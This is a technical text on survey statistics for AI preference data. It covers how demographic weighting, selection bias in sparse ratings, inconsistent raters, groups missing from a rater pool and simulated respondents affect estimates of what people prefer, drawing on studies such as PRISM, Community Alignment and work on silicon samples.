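If people in the same demographic cell agreed about everything, it would not matter which of them took part. The more they disagree, the more hidden selection can skew the data.

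Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected evidence that bears on both sides. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe odds and not points on the scale.)

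Yet people within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups tested. Age had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had none on helpfulness ratings, so the traits worth weighting on depend on the quality being rated.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, using DPO on seven language models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Averaged over the seven:

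- Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.
- Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points.
- Training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised emotional awareness by 4.6 points.

So group differences do affect the model's behaviour. But these comparisons replace one group entirely with another, while weighting only adjusts the mix. If the effect is proportional, reweighting a pool from 70% women to 50% would raise toxicity by about 0.7 points. The way ratings were combined had a larger effect. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 8.4 points more than keeping only the majority verdict on each response.

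As the HUMAINE results showed, traits can explain very little about individual votes and still matter for the average. The largest shift that weighting can produce is

largest shift = σ × √(share of variation explained) × standard deviation of the weights

when the weights average 1. In the original three-age-group example, age explains less than 6% of the variation in votes, yet weighting moves the result by 14 points. If age explained 1%, the same weights could move it by about 7 points at most, and usually less. That is enough to reverse a close contest.

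By the same arithmetic, an unrecorded trait that explained 10% of the variation and was as unbalanced as age is in the example could bias the result by up to 23 points. Demographic weighting can correct the part of the bias explained by demographics, which may be worth doing, but a close match to the census is poor evidence of how much bias remains.

### When the answer decides who responds

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their responses, but few people click either. If displeased users click more often than satisfied ones, whether users give a rating depends on what that rating would be, and adjusting for demographic traits is unlikely to remove the resulting bias, whichever traits are used.

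Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive, while an earlier version of their method put the true share of satisfactory responses at 83%. Their new method needs no personal information about users:

1. Software sorts conversations into topics by the meaning of their text.
2. For each topic, it counts the conversations, the positive ratings and the negative ratings.
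3. A hierarchical model estimates the share of good responses in each topic, and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. It partially pools the topics, as MRP does with cells.
4. The estimates are averaged according to each topic's share of all conversations, including those without a rating.

The last step is post-stratification with topics in place of demographic cells. The new element is the selection model. Let q be the share of good responses in a topic, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user clicks and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then, on average,

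positive ratings / conversations = q × r₊

negative ratings / conversations = (1 − q) × r₋

This assumes that users click the button that matches their opinion and that, within a topic, only satisfaction affects whether they click. Even then, two equations cannot determine three unknowns. Suppose a topic has 10,000 conversations, 350 positive ratings and 650 negative ones. All of the following fit perfectly:

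| Good responses (q) | Satisfied users who click (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who click (r₋) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% | 13% |
| 70% | 5% | 22% |

More ratings of the same kind would not narrow this down, so Morandi and Viswanathan add loose starting assumptions from outside the ratings that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. For the topic above, the first assumption alone would put q at 50%, and the second alone would put it at 57%.

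The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. They counted responses scoring at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made the true share of good responses 62%. They then hid the scores and simulated users whose click rates differed across 18 topics. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

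| Method | Estimate (truth: 62%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive ratings | 26% | Not given |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | Not given |
| Topic model with one click rate per topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Separate click rates, weak assumptions | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate click rates, outside information | 55% | 38% to 72% |

In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the interval from the full method always contained the true value, though it was typically 40 points wide. The interval from the topic model with one click rate was typically 6 points wide and never contained the true value. Both models fitted the visible ratings about equally well, so checking the fit would not have shown which one to trust.

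The test favoured the method because simulated satisfied users clicked at an average rate of 7%, which matched the starting assumption. When the simulation made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to click, the full method was off by 12.5 points and the raw share by only 2.5. The method also dropped almost half of the conversations because they fitted no topic.

Setting the assumptions for a real product is harder. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the feedback counts, but calculating click rates from counts requires already knowing the share of good responses. Their shortcut assumes this share is 50%. For the topic above, it gives a click rate of 7% for satisfied users and a ratio of 1.86, which together imply a q of 50% again. The assumptions are loose, so the model can move away from that figure, but the topic's own counts provide no evidence for a different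 value.

They also recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. If a developer drew those conversations at random, the set would supply the missing information directly. The developer would need to collect some new judgments, but no demographic data.

### Answers that do not reflect a preference

Everything so far assumes that a recorded choice is what the rater prefers. Weighting cannot correct a wrong answer and may magnify it, as happened with the inattentive older raters in the original example. Raters who let software answer for them cause a similar problem, because their recorded traits describe someone who did not make the judgment.

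Attentive raters can also give answers that don't reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in PRISM by finding pairs of scores that one rater had given to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

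In 44 of those inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 showed no real preference. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model.

These scores may understate how consistently raters choose between responses. PRISM's participants scored up to four responses side by side, so a plain greeting could score well next to poor alternatives and badly next to good ones. Preference training uses only the order of the responses, which might have stayed the same even if the scores changed.

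PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, has a clearer problem. Each of three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words, and 17% of the time a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because somebody who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores near the top of the scale has less room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove people with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri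 and colleagues do not settle whether removing them would improve a reward model.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so weighting by those traits would not reduce its influence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions might also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026), but they have not yet tested this.

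Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If older and younger raters differed in this way, a weighted average would combine answers to two different questions. Consistency checks would miss the problem, because each person could apply their own meaning reliably. Asking a few raters how they read the instructions might reveal it.

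Repeating a few comparisons for the same rater, with the wording or order changed, would at least show how stable the rater's choices are. This requires a pseudonymous number to link the rater's answers, but no facts about who the rater is.

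## When a group is missing altogether

Suppose the 50 older raters in the three-age-group example had never signed up. The remaining 700 young and 250 middle-aged raters would have to represent a population in which 35% of people are older. The weight for older people would be 35% divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Why the weights fail

Inverse-probability weighting breaks down for the same reason. A person with no chance of taking part adds nothing to the total, however often the survey runs. Both methods need what statisticians call the positivity condition:

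P(R = 1 | x) > 0 for every combination of traits x in the population

People must have some chance of taking part, whatever their combination of recorded traits. Beresovsky and colleagues interpret this as requiring overlap, meaning that every combination must be possible both among the volunteers and in the reference sample. An analyst can look for failures by listing the combinations that appear in a census or reference sample but not among the raters.

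A missing cell is easy to overlook because a program that averages over the cells it finds will skip the empty one and rescale the others. In the example, young people would count for 46% and middle-aged people for 54%, which gives 59.2% for A. This is a good estimate for those two groups combined, but it is ten points too high for all adults, because the target population has unintentionally changed. The usual diagnostic, Kish's effective sample size, even improves, rising from 326 to 683 because the weights of 7 are gone, and the margin of error falls from more than 5 points to less than 4.

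Raking can hide the gap completely. In the earlier example with age and education, graduates aged 45 or over made up 10% of the population. If the sample had none, their cell would stay at zero through every multiplication, and raking would settle on these values:

| | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45 and over, degree | 45 and over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
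| Raked sample | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

Half of the raked sample is under 45 and 30% has a degree, exactly as in the population, so an analyst who checked only those totals would find nothing wrong.

### Missing by chance or out of reach

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish random failures of positivity from structural ones. They write about comparing medical treatments, but the distinction also applies to surveys. A random failure means that members of a group could have taken part but none happened to. A structural failure means that they could not have taken part, for example because they had no internet access for an online study or didn't speak its language. Recruiting more people by the same route will eventually fill random gaps but not structural ones.

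Even a large recruitment platform can have too few members of a group to include it in a study. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in five countries to judge which of two model responses was more typical of their country's values. They found 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific, but the platform had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the human evaluation left out both countries.

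When an analyst crosses several traits, the number of cells left empty by chance grows quickly. If K cells are all the same size, the chance that a given cell gets none of n randomly drawn raters is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to PRISM's groupings of age, gender and ethnicity, then adds other traits one at a time.

| Traits | Cells | Empty with 300 raters | Empty with 1,000 | Empty with 10,000 |
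|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity | 108 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus education (4 levels) | 432 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Plus region (4 levels) | 1,728 | 84% | 56% | 0.3% |
| Plus party (3 levels) | 5,184 | 94% | 82% | 15% |

Real cells vary greatly in size, so even more of them would be empty, though most of the empty ones would be small. So although recording more traits, as advised earlier, makes ignorable selection more plausible, it also makes positivity less plausible.

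The expected count helps distinguish the two kinds of gap. A cell expected to hold five raters would be empty by chance less than 1% of the time, so if it is empty, something is probably keeping members of that group out.

A group can also be missing from a cell that looks full. The original example has 50 older raters, but if they all joined online, older people who never use the internet had no chance of being included. The weight of 7 is finite, and a check on age would not reveal the gap. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (Zhang, 2018) shows that the estimate is still valid if, within the cell, taking part is unrelated to the answer. Older people who are offline can therefore be left out if they would have answered, on average, like those who are online, but that is hard to believe for questions about chatbots.

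### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the missing group, the data still limit the answer. Young people contribute 0.30 × 70% = 21 points to the population's support for A, and middle-aged people contribute 0.35 × 50% = 17.5 points. Older people contribute somewhere between nothing, if they all prefer B, and 35 points, if they all prefer A:

- Lowest possible share: 21 + 17.5 + 0 = 38.5%
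- Highest possible share: 21 + 17.5 + 35 = 73.5%

The width of this range equals the missing group's share of the population. A million more young and middle-aged raters would make the two ends more precise but would not bring them closer together. Since the range includes 50%, we cannot tell from the data which response the population prefers.

When a group is missing from the data, the known groups can still establish that a majority prefers option A if they agree strongly enough. Let P be the share of the population that is missing and m the support for A among the rest. A is certain to have a majority only if (1 − P) × m exceeds 50%. With 35% missing, m has to be above 77%. With 10% missing, 56% is enough, so many comparisons can still be settled when the gap is small.

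### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

An analyst who is willing to assume something about older people can shorten the range:

| Assumption about older people | Range for the population |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% to 73.5% |
| No keener on A than middle-aged people | 38.5% to 56% |
| Within 20 points of middle-aged people | 49% to 63% |

The data do not support any of these assumptions, but readers can see what each one contributes and reject any that seem wrong.

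*An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers who are disproportionately healthy and well educated. The paper tests whether an extra year at school raises a person's chance of earning more than £31,000 a year, using a 1972 reform that raised the school-leaving age in England from 15 to 16. Without correction, the estimated effect was 18 percentage points.

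They then let the chance of joining the study depend in an unknown way on sex, education, income and exercise, requiring only that everybody's chance was at least 1%. The possible effects ran from −151 to +269 points, which is useless, since no effect on a probability can exceed 100 points. Next they added what was known or plausible about the volunteers:

- More education, income or exercise does not make people less likely to join.
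- Being male does not make people more likely to join.
- 5.5% of the people invited took part.
- 49.5% of the population in the relevant age group is male.

The range shrank to between 18 and 27 points. Allowing for random error widened it to between 0.3 and 46 points, which still excluded zero. Most of the narrowing came from a few population figures and common-sense assumptions about who volunteers, and none of it required more information about the participants.

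The method does not cover a group with no chance of joining. The range is finite only because everyone is assumed to have at least a 1% chance of joining, so that no volunteer stands for more than 100 people, and that assumption is false for a missing group. Assuming a shape for the distribution of answers, another common way to narrow bounds, also helps little here. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, bounded the average mathematics score of Aymara students, an Indigenous minority in Chile, some of whom do not take the national test. Assuming a symmetric distribution of scores narrowed the range from 410–591 to 426–578. They note that plausible shape assumptions are less common for yes-or-no outcomes, and a vote between two responses is such an outcome.

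### Filling the cell from other groups

Most analysts want a single number. There are several ways to get one, but they all amount to guessing how older people would have voted.

The most honest option is to redefine the target and report the result as the view of young and middle-aged adults. In their tutorial, Liu and colleagues recommend a version of this for treatment comparisons, where researchers drop or downweight the kinds of patient who almost always get the same treatment, so the answer is valid for a narrower population. This is reasonable if the developer discloses the narrower scope and the product is really for that population, but what older people want remains unknown.

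Merging cells combines older people with the nearest group that has raters. Zhang points out that post-stratification is impossible with empty cells, and describes using categories coarse enough that each contains somebody. If "middle-aged" becomes "middle-aged or older", the 250 middle-aged raters represent 70% of the population, and the estimate is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 50% = 56%. This assumes that older people vote like middle-aged people.

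Calibration under a linear model assumes that answers change linearly with the recorded traits, and that the same trend continues into the missing group. If the three age groups are scored 1, 2 and 3, the population's average score is 0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.05. No rater scores above 2, so non-negative weights cannot produce this average. Middle-aged raters must get 105% of the total weight and young raters −5%, which makes the estimate 1.05 × 50% − 0.05 × 70% = 49%. Support is 20 points lower among middle-aged raters than among young ones, and using the negative weight amounts to assuming that it is another 20 points lower among older people.

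Zhang describes a more elaborate version that Kim and Rao presented in a talk in 2018. It fills in the missing answers of a reference sample:

1. For each person in the reference sample, look for a volunteer with very similar traits. If there is one, copy that volunteer's answer.
2. Set aside the people who have no similar volunteer, since they probably belong to a group that could not take part.
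3. Adjust the weights of the matched people until their trait totals equal those of the whole reference sample, including the people set aside.

The third step works if the same linear relation between traits and answers holds for people who could take part and people who couldn't. Zhang objects that this can only be an assumption about those who couldn't, because the sample contains no evidence about them.

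If age is the only trait, MRP's partial-pooling formula estimates the missing group from the other groups, here by averaging 70% and 50%. The estimate is therefore 60% for older people and 59.5% for the population, which is close to the result of dropping the cell.

| Method | Implied support for A among older people | Estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the cell | 59% | 59% |
| Partial pooling | 60% | 59.5% |
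| Merge with middle-aged people | 50% | 56% |
| Continue the straight line | 30% | 49% |
| Truth in the example | 30% | 49% |

The straight line gets the right answer only because the example has a steady trend. If 60% of older people had preferred A, the straight line would have been the worst of the four methods and partial pooling the best. The votes of the 950 raters are equally consistent with every row, so the analyst cannot use them to choose a method.

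MRP is much more useful when only a combination is missing. If the sample has no older women with degrees but plenty of older women, older graduates and female graduates, the model can add up the separate effects of age, gender and education. Its estimate will be wrong only to the extent that the combination has an effect beyond those separate ones. MRP is therefore a good remedy for the many small gaps that appear by chance when traits are crossed, but a poor one when an entire age group or language community is missing.

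### Confident intervals around the wrong answer

*Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues, 2024) simulates surveys in which part of the population can never take part. The simulated population had 100,000 people with three traits, one of them standing in for age. In the harshest scenario, each person had a score based on these traits, and the quarter with the lowest scores had no chance of selection, to imitate an online survey that misses people without internet access. The volunteers made up about a fifth of the population, and a random sample of 500 people supplied traits but no answers.

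They compared several ways of filling in the answers of the random sample:

- Regression predicts each person's answer from their traits with a linear model.
- Nearest-neighbour matching copies the answer of the volunteers with the most similar traits.
- Predictive mean matching, the method under study, copies the answer of the volunteers with the most similar *predicted* answers.

When answers really did depend on the traits in a straight line, the 95% intervals contained the true average 90% to 97% of the time. When the relation was curved, the results were very different:

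| Method | Some people less likely to be reachable | A quarter of people unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 95.8% | 30.4% |
| Predictive mean matching | 93.8% | 57.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 94.2% | 91.8% |

The 57.6% means that intervals meant to contain the true value 95 times in 100 contained it about 58 times. Selection depended only on recorded traits, so it was ignorable throughout, and there were roughly 20,000 volunteers. The intervals failed because the model extended a straight line into a region where the true relation was curved and there were no volunteers whose data could show the curve.

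Nearest-neighbour matching did well here, but that doesn't justify relying on it. It needs volunteers who closely resemble the missing people, and close matches become rarer as the number of traits grows. In another simulation by the researchers, which used about 50 traits and gave everyone some chance of taking part, the method's intervals contained the true value at most 3% of the time for three of the four outcomes tested.

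### What a small new sample is worth

The alternative is to ask some older people. With a random sample of 50, of whom 30% prefer A, the variance of the population estimate is the sum of three parts:

0.30² × (0.7 × 0.3)/700 + 0.35² × (0.5 × 0.5)/250 + 0.35² × (0.3 × 0.7)/50 = 0.00066

The square root is 2.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Fifty people have replaced a 35-point range. Even fewer would help a great deal:

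| New older raters | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 (half of the worst-case range) |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 7 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 200 | 3 |

The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for choosing between new data and an adjustment. A random sample of m people from an evenly divided group typically misses the group's true share by √(0.25/m), so an adjustment that misses by b is about as accurate as a random sample of 0.25/b² people. That is about six people for an error of 20 points, 25 for 10 points and 100 for 5 points. Merging the older group with the middle-aged one was off by 20 points, so a random sample of six older people would have done about as well.

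A developer should therefore collect new data when a missing group is large enough to change the result and nobody has good grounds for predicting its answers to within about 10 points. This describes most structural gaps, because the factors that keep people out of a dataset (language, age, no internet connection) are also reasons to expect different opinions about chatbots. Adjustment is good enough for small combinations of traits that nobody in the sample happens to have. A group that makes up 1% of the population can move the average by at most one point, so the average doesn't need correcting for it, but a developer who cares about that group's own experience still has to ask its members.

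How the new raters are recruited matters more than how many there are. Fifty older people recruited from the same website would probably be the technology-minded ones described in the previous section, 60% of whom preferred A, and the estimate would return to 59.5%. Reaching other older people may take letters, telephone calls or interviewers who speak another language, so each will cost more than an ordinary online rater. But only a small number are needed, and recruiters have to establish only one fact about each person: that they belong to the missing group.

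Sampling only the missing group is also more efficient than sampling the whole population. Zhang considers combining the volunteers with a random sample of the whole population, giving each source a share that depends on its error. With 50 new people of all ages, the best mix would give the volunteers' unweighted 65% about a sixth of the influence, and the typical error would be 6.5 points. With 50 older people instead, the typical error falls to 2.6 points. However, sampling only older people means assuming that the young and middle-aged raters were typical of their age groups, whereas a random sample of the whole population also tests that assumption.

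### Answers that nobody was shown

Prompts and responses can be missing from a dataset, just as groups of people can. If a preference dataset contains no questions about bereavement, reweighting can't correct the gap, because calculating the weight would again require dividing by zero. If raters never see a religious answer to a question about bereavement, they can't choose one. A devout rater still has to pick something, so the dataset will record a preference for one secular answer over another, and giving that rater a weight of 7 will count that preference seven times.

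Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who built the Community Alignment dataset, measured how much is missing in this way. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared responses to each that expressed contrasting values. Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security ("survival") to valuing self-expression. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each chose their favourite responses to 20 of the prompts. In every country, their choices spread widely across both dimensions.

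The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Developers usually build a preference dataset by drawing several responses independently from one or more models. When the researchers drew four responses from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

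Asking a single model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling because each response makes similar ones less likely.

To measure the effect of the missing answers, the researchers trained two Llama models on PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent ones from a single model, PRISM's own from 21 models, and four written together by one model. GPT-4o, in place of human raters, picked the response that best fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. With either set of independent responses, the trained models barely moved towards the value, beating the original model about half the time. With the responses written together, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

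This is in effect an extreme test of reweighting, because every judgment in the dataset came from the same point of view, as if one group had been given all the weight. The models still could not learn that group's preferences from the usual responses. The same GPT-4o judge also scored the results, and it agreed with human labels only 78% to 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because all three sets had the same judge, so any difference must come from the responses. That seems right for the comparison, but it doesn't show that real traditional raters would be happy with the trained models.

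Community Alignment applies the method. Two-thirds of its 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four responses at a time. In the opening round, three came from negatively correlated sampling and one was Llama's default answer. Conversations continued for two to four rounds, with raters writing the later prompts themselves. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and raters explained 44% of the choices in their own words. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which provides the direct disagreements that keep weights effective in training.

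The dataset still has gaps. The raters came from five countries through a commercial labelling platform, and the responses include only the values that one model produced when asked for variety. But missing responses are far easier to add than missing raters. A developer can write the responses, or have a model write them, and show them to the existing raters without learning anything more about those raters.

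## Filling gaps with simulated respondents

A language model can write the responses missing from a preference dataset, and it might also be able to stand in for the missing people. A simulated respondent is a language model that answers as a person with given traits would, and researchers call a set of such answers a silicon sample. The method needs no new raters and no personal data about existing ones. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), for example, draws its simulated respondents' traits from a group's demographic distribution, so it uses no real person's record.

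In the three-age-group example, a developer with no older raters would use a model to simulate the votes of thousands of older people. If 30% of those simulated votes went to response A, the population estimate would be the correct 49%.

### How a model answers for a group

The simplest method is a persona prompt, such as "Imagine you are a woman over 65", followed by the question. The developer can run the prompt many times and count the answers, or ask once for the percentage of the group that would choose each option. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with 15 models and three surveys. Asking for percentages generally matched real answers better than counting repeated answers, but adding the persona hardly helped. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the strongest model from each of five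 families averaged 80.1 without a persona and 81.1 with one.

A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on surveys that report how each group answered. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, minimise this loss for each question and group:

loss = sum over options of h × log(h / m)

Here h is the share of the group that chose an option and m is the share the model predicts. If 30% of older people prefer A and the model predicts 50%, the loss is 0.08. A prediction of 90% gives 1.03, and a correct one gives zero. Because the loss compares the full distribution of answers, predicting the group's most popular answer for everyone does not lower it.

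A lighter form of supervision corrects the model's output without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues used questions for which they had human answers to fit a regression that estimates real shares from predicted ones. If 80–20 predictions usually correspond to 60–40 splits among people, the regression shrinks similar predictions on new questions accordingly.

### The case for simulation

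Suh and colleagues have some of the best results. They trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups defined by traits such as education and region. They tested the models on about 500 other questions from the panel and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The distance between predicted and real answers was 32% to 46% smaller than with the best alternative method on the Pew questions, and 39% to 42% smaller on the General Social Survey questions.

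The training also improved predictions for age bands, although none of the 22 groups was an age band. For people aged 65 and over, it cut a small Llama model's distance from 0.195 to 0.115. On a question with two options, a distance of 0.115 would be an error of 11.5 percentage points. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, such a prediction is about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people, which is useful given that a developer can produce one for any question in seconds.

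However, the training data did include older people's survey answers, which contributed to the totals for graduates, Southerners and other groups. Only the label "65 and over" was new, so the test was easier than predicting the answers of a group that nobody had surveyed.

Other studies also favour training over prompting alone. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a model trained on about 2.9 million responses from social science experiments predicted the results of unseen experiments with 30% less error than GPT-4o. Kambhatla and colleagues' regression improved the match in 95% of the settings they tried, by 16 points on average, but by only about five points when they had asked the model for percentages from the start. One to ten examples could be enough, but each example is a whole group's answers to a question. The correction also made predictions worse for some groups.

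### Accuracy by subgroup in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 questions from the World Values Survey, and asked models to predict each group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 groups that combined two traits, such as Malay people aged 35 to 44.

They then trained seven small open models on 50 other groups. Average accuracy on the 48 unseen combinations rose by 17 points, and the best model reached 72%. The training groups included every age band, ethnicity and religion separately, so the models only had to combine traits they had already been trained on. MRP also handles this kind of gap well.

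The table gives average accuracy for the seven models on some of the unseen groups.

| Group | People surveyed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Malay, 55–64 | 46 | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| Indian, 35–44 | 51 | 40.7% | 60.7% |
| Chinese, 55–64 | 306 | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| Chinese, 25–34 | 252 | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 44.0% | 62.5% |
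| Indian Hindu | 109 | 44.3% | 66.9% |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 49.4% | 67.0% |

Predictions improved for every group, but not equally, even though the training data represented each group equally. Malay people aged 55 to 64 started near the bottom and improved the least of any combination of age and ethnicity. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups narrowed, but the gap widened on a measure that also counts how far off a wrong answer is. On that measure, the best group's error went from 28% below the worst group's to about 34% below. The models did worst on ethnic minorities and older people, who are also among those most likely to be missing from a pool of raters.

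### A comparison with simple baselines

A simulated respondent should at least predict a person's answers better than a table of how similar people usually answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave two Claude and two Llama models the traits of about 100 real people per question and had them predict each person's answer. The main baseline was a lookup table, built from other respondents' answers, that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits.

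| Method | US attitudes: correct answers | Values in 63 countries: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 59% | 39% |
| Models giving one answer | 50% to 59% | 17% to 25% |
| Models giving probabilities | 51% to 59% | 18% to 28% |

No model beat the table, although the models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well when asked for probabilities. The table contained real answers from the same groups, which a developer lacks for a missing group. So the benchmark shows that simulation adds little where data exist, but a fair test for a missing group would remove that group's answers from the table too.

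Chen and colleagues also found that the models greatly exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. When the researchers used the simulated answers to find which group was most strongly in favour on each question, they picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

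This matters for the missing older raters because the developer is relying on the model to estimate how their views differ from those of younger raters. If the simulation exaggerated the age gap and put older people's support for A at 10% instead of 30%, the population estimate would be 42%.

### Too little variety within groups

Exaggerated differences between groups often come with too little variety within each group, which researchers call flattening. Suppose again that 30% of older people prefer A. With no other information, the best guess about any one older person is that they prefer B. A model that always guessed B for older people would be right 70% of the time, but its answers would show no support for A among them. The population estimate would then be 38.5%, the lowest possible given the other raters' votes.

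*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured flattening with 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. The study simulated each person from a persona made up of their traits and values, then compared the real and simulated answers to 15 questions on attitudes. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the answer of the person they were meant to match.

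Running the same prompt repeatedly does not restore the missing variety. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona leaves unexplained. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and the same Singapore survey as Tan and colleagues. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied too little and the relationships between them were distorted.

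### Correct totals from unrealistic people

Simulated respondents can match the real totals on every question yet combine opinions in ways that few real people do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. For each real person, they measured the distance to the nearest simulated person and to the nearest other real person. They then divided the 95th percentile of the first set of distances by the 95th percentile of the second. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would.

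They ran six language models on two American surveys, usually comparing 100 simulated people with 100 real people who shared certain traits.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
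| Language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Language models, corrected to match the real shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

A simple statistical model that draws each answer separately ignores all connections between a person's opinions, so it can produce someone who never prays but considers religion very important. The language models still covered real people less well than this model did. Correcting their answers to match the real shares on every question helped, but the statistical model remained ahead. It had an advantage, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they tested it on. Stronger language models did not close the gap, and neither did simulating 10,000 people per group with the open models that the researchers ran at that scale.

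Unrealistic simulated respondents don't affect a reward model trained on pooled votes as long as the vote totals for each comparison are right, because the model doesn't depend on who cast each vote. They are a problem when a developer wants to know whether the same minority is dissatisfied across many topics, or wants to train a model that adapts to individual raters.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

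Rectification, also called prediction-powered inference, uses a small human sample to measure how wrong the simulation is. It has three steps:

1. Have the model predict the answers of a large number of people whose traits are known, and average the predictions.
2. Ask a small random sample of people from the same population, and have the model predict their answers too.
3. Calculate the average gap between the human and predicted answers in the small sample, and add it to the average from the first step.

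With f for the model's prediction, y for a human answer, N people in the large file and n in the small sample, the formula is

estimate = (sum of f in the large file) / N + (sum of (y − f) in the small sample) / n
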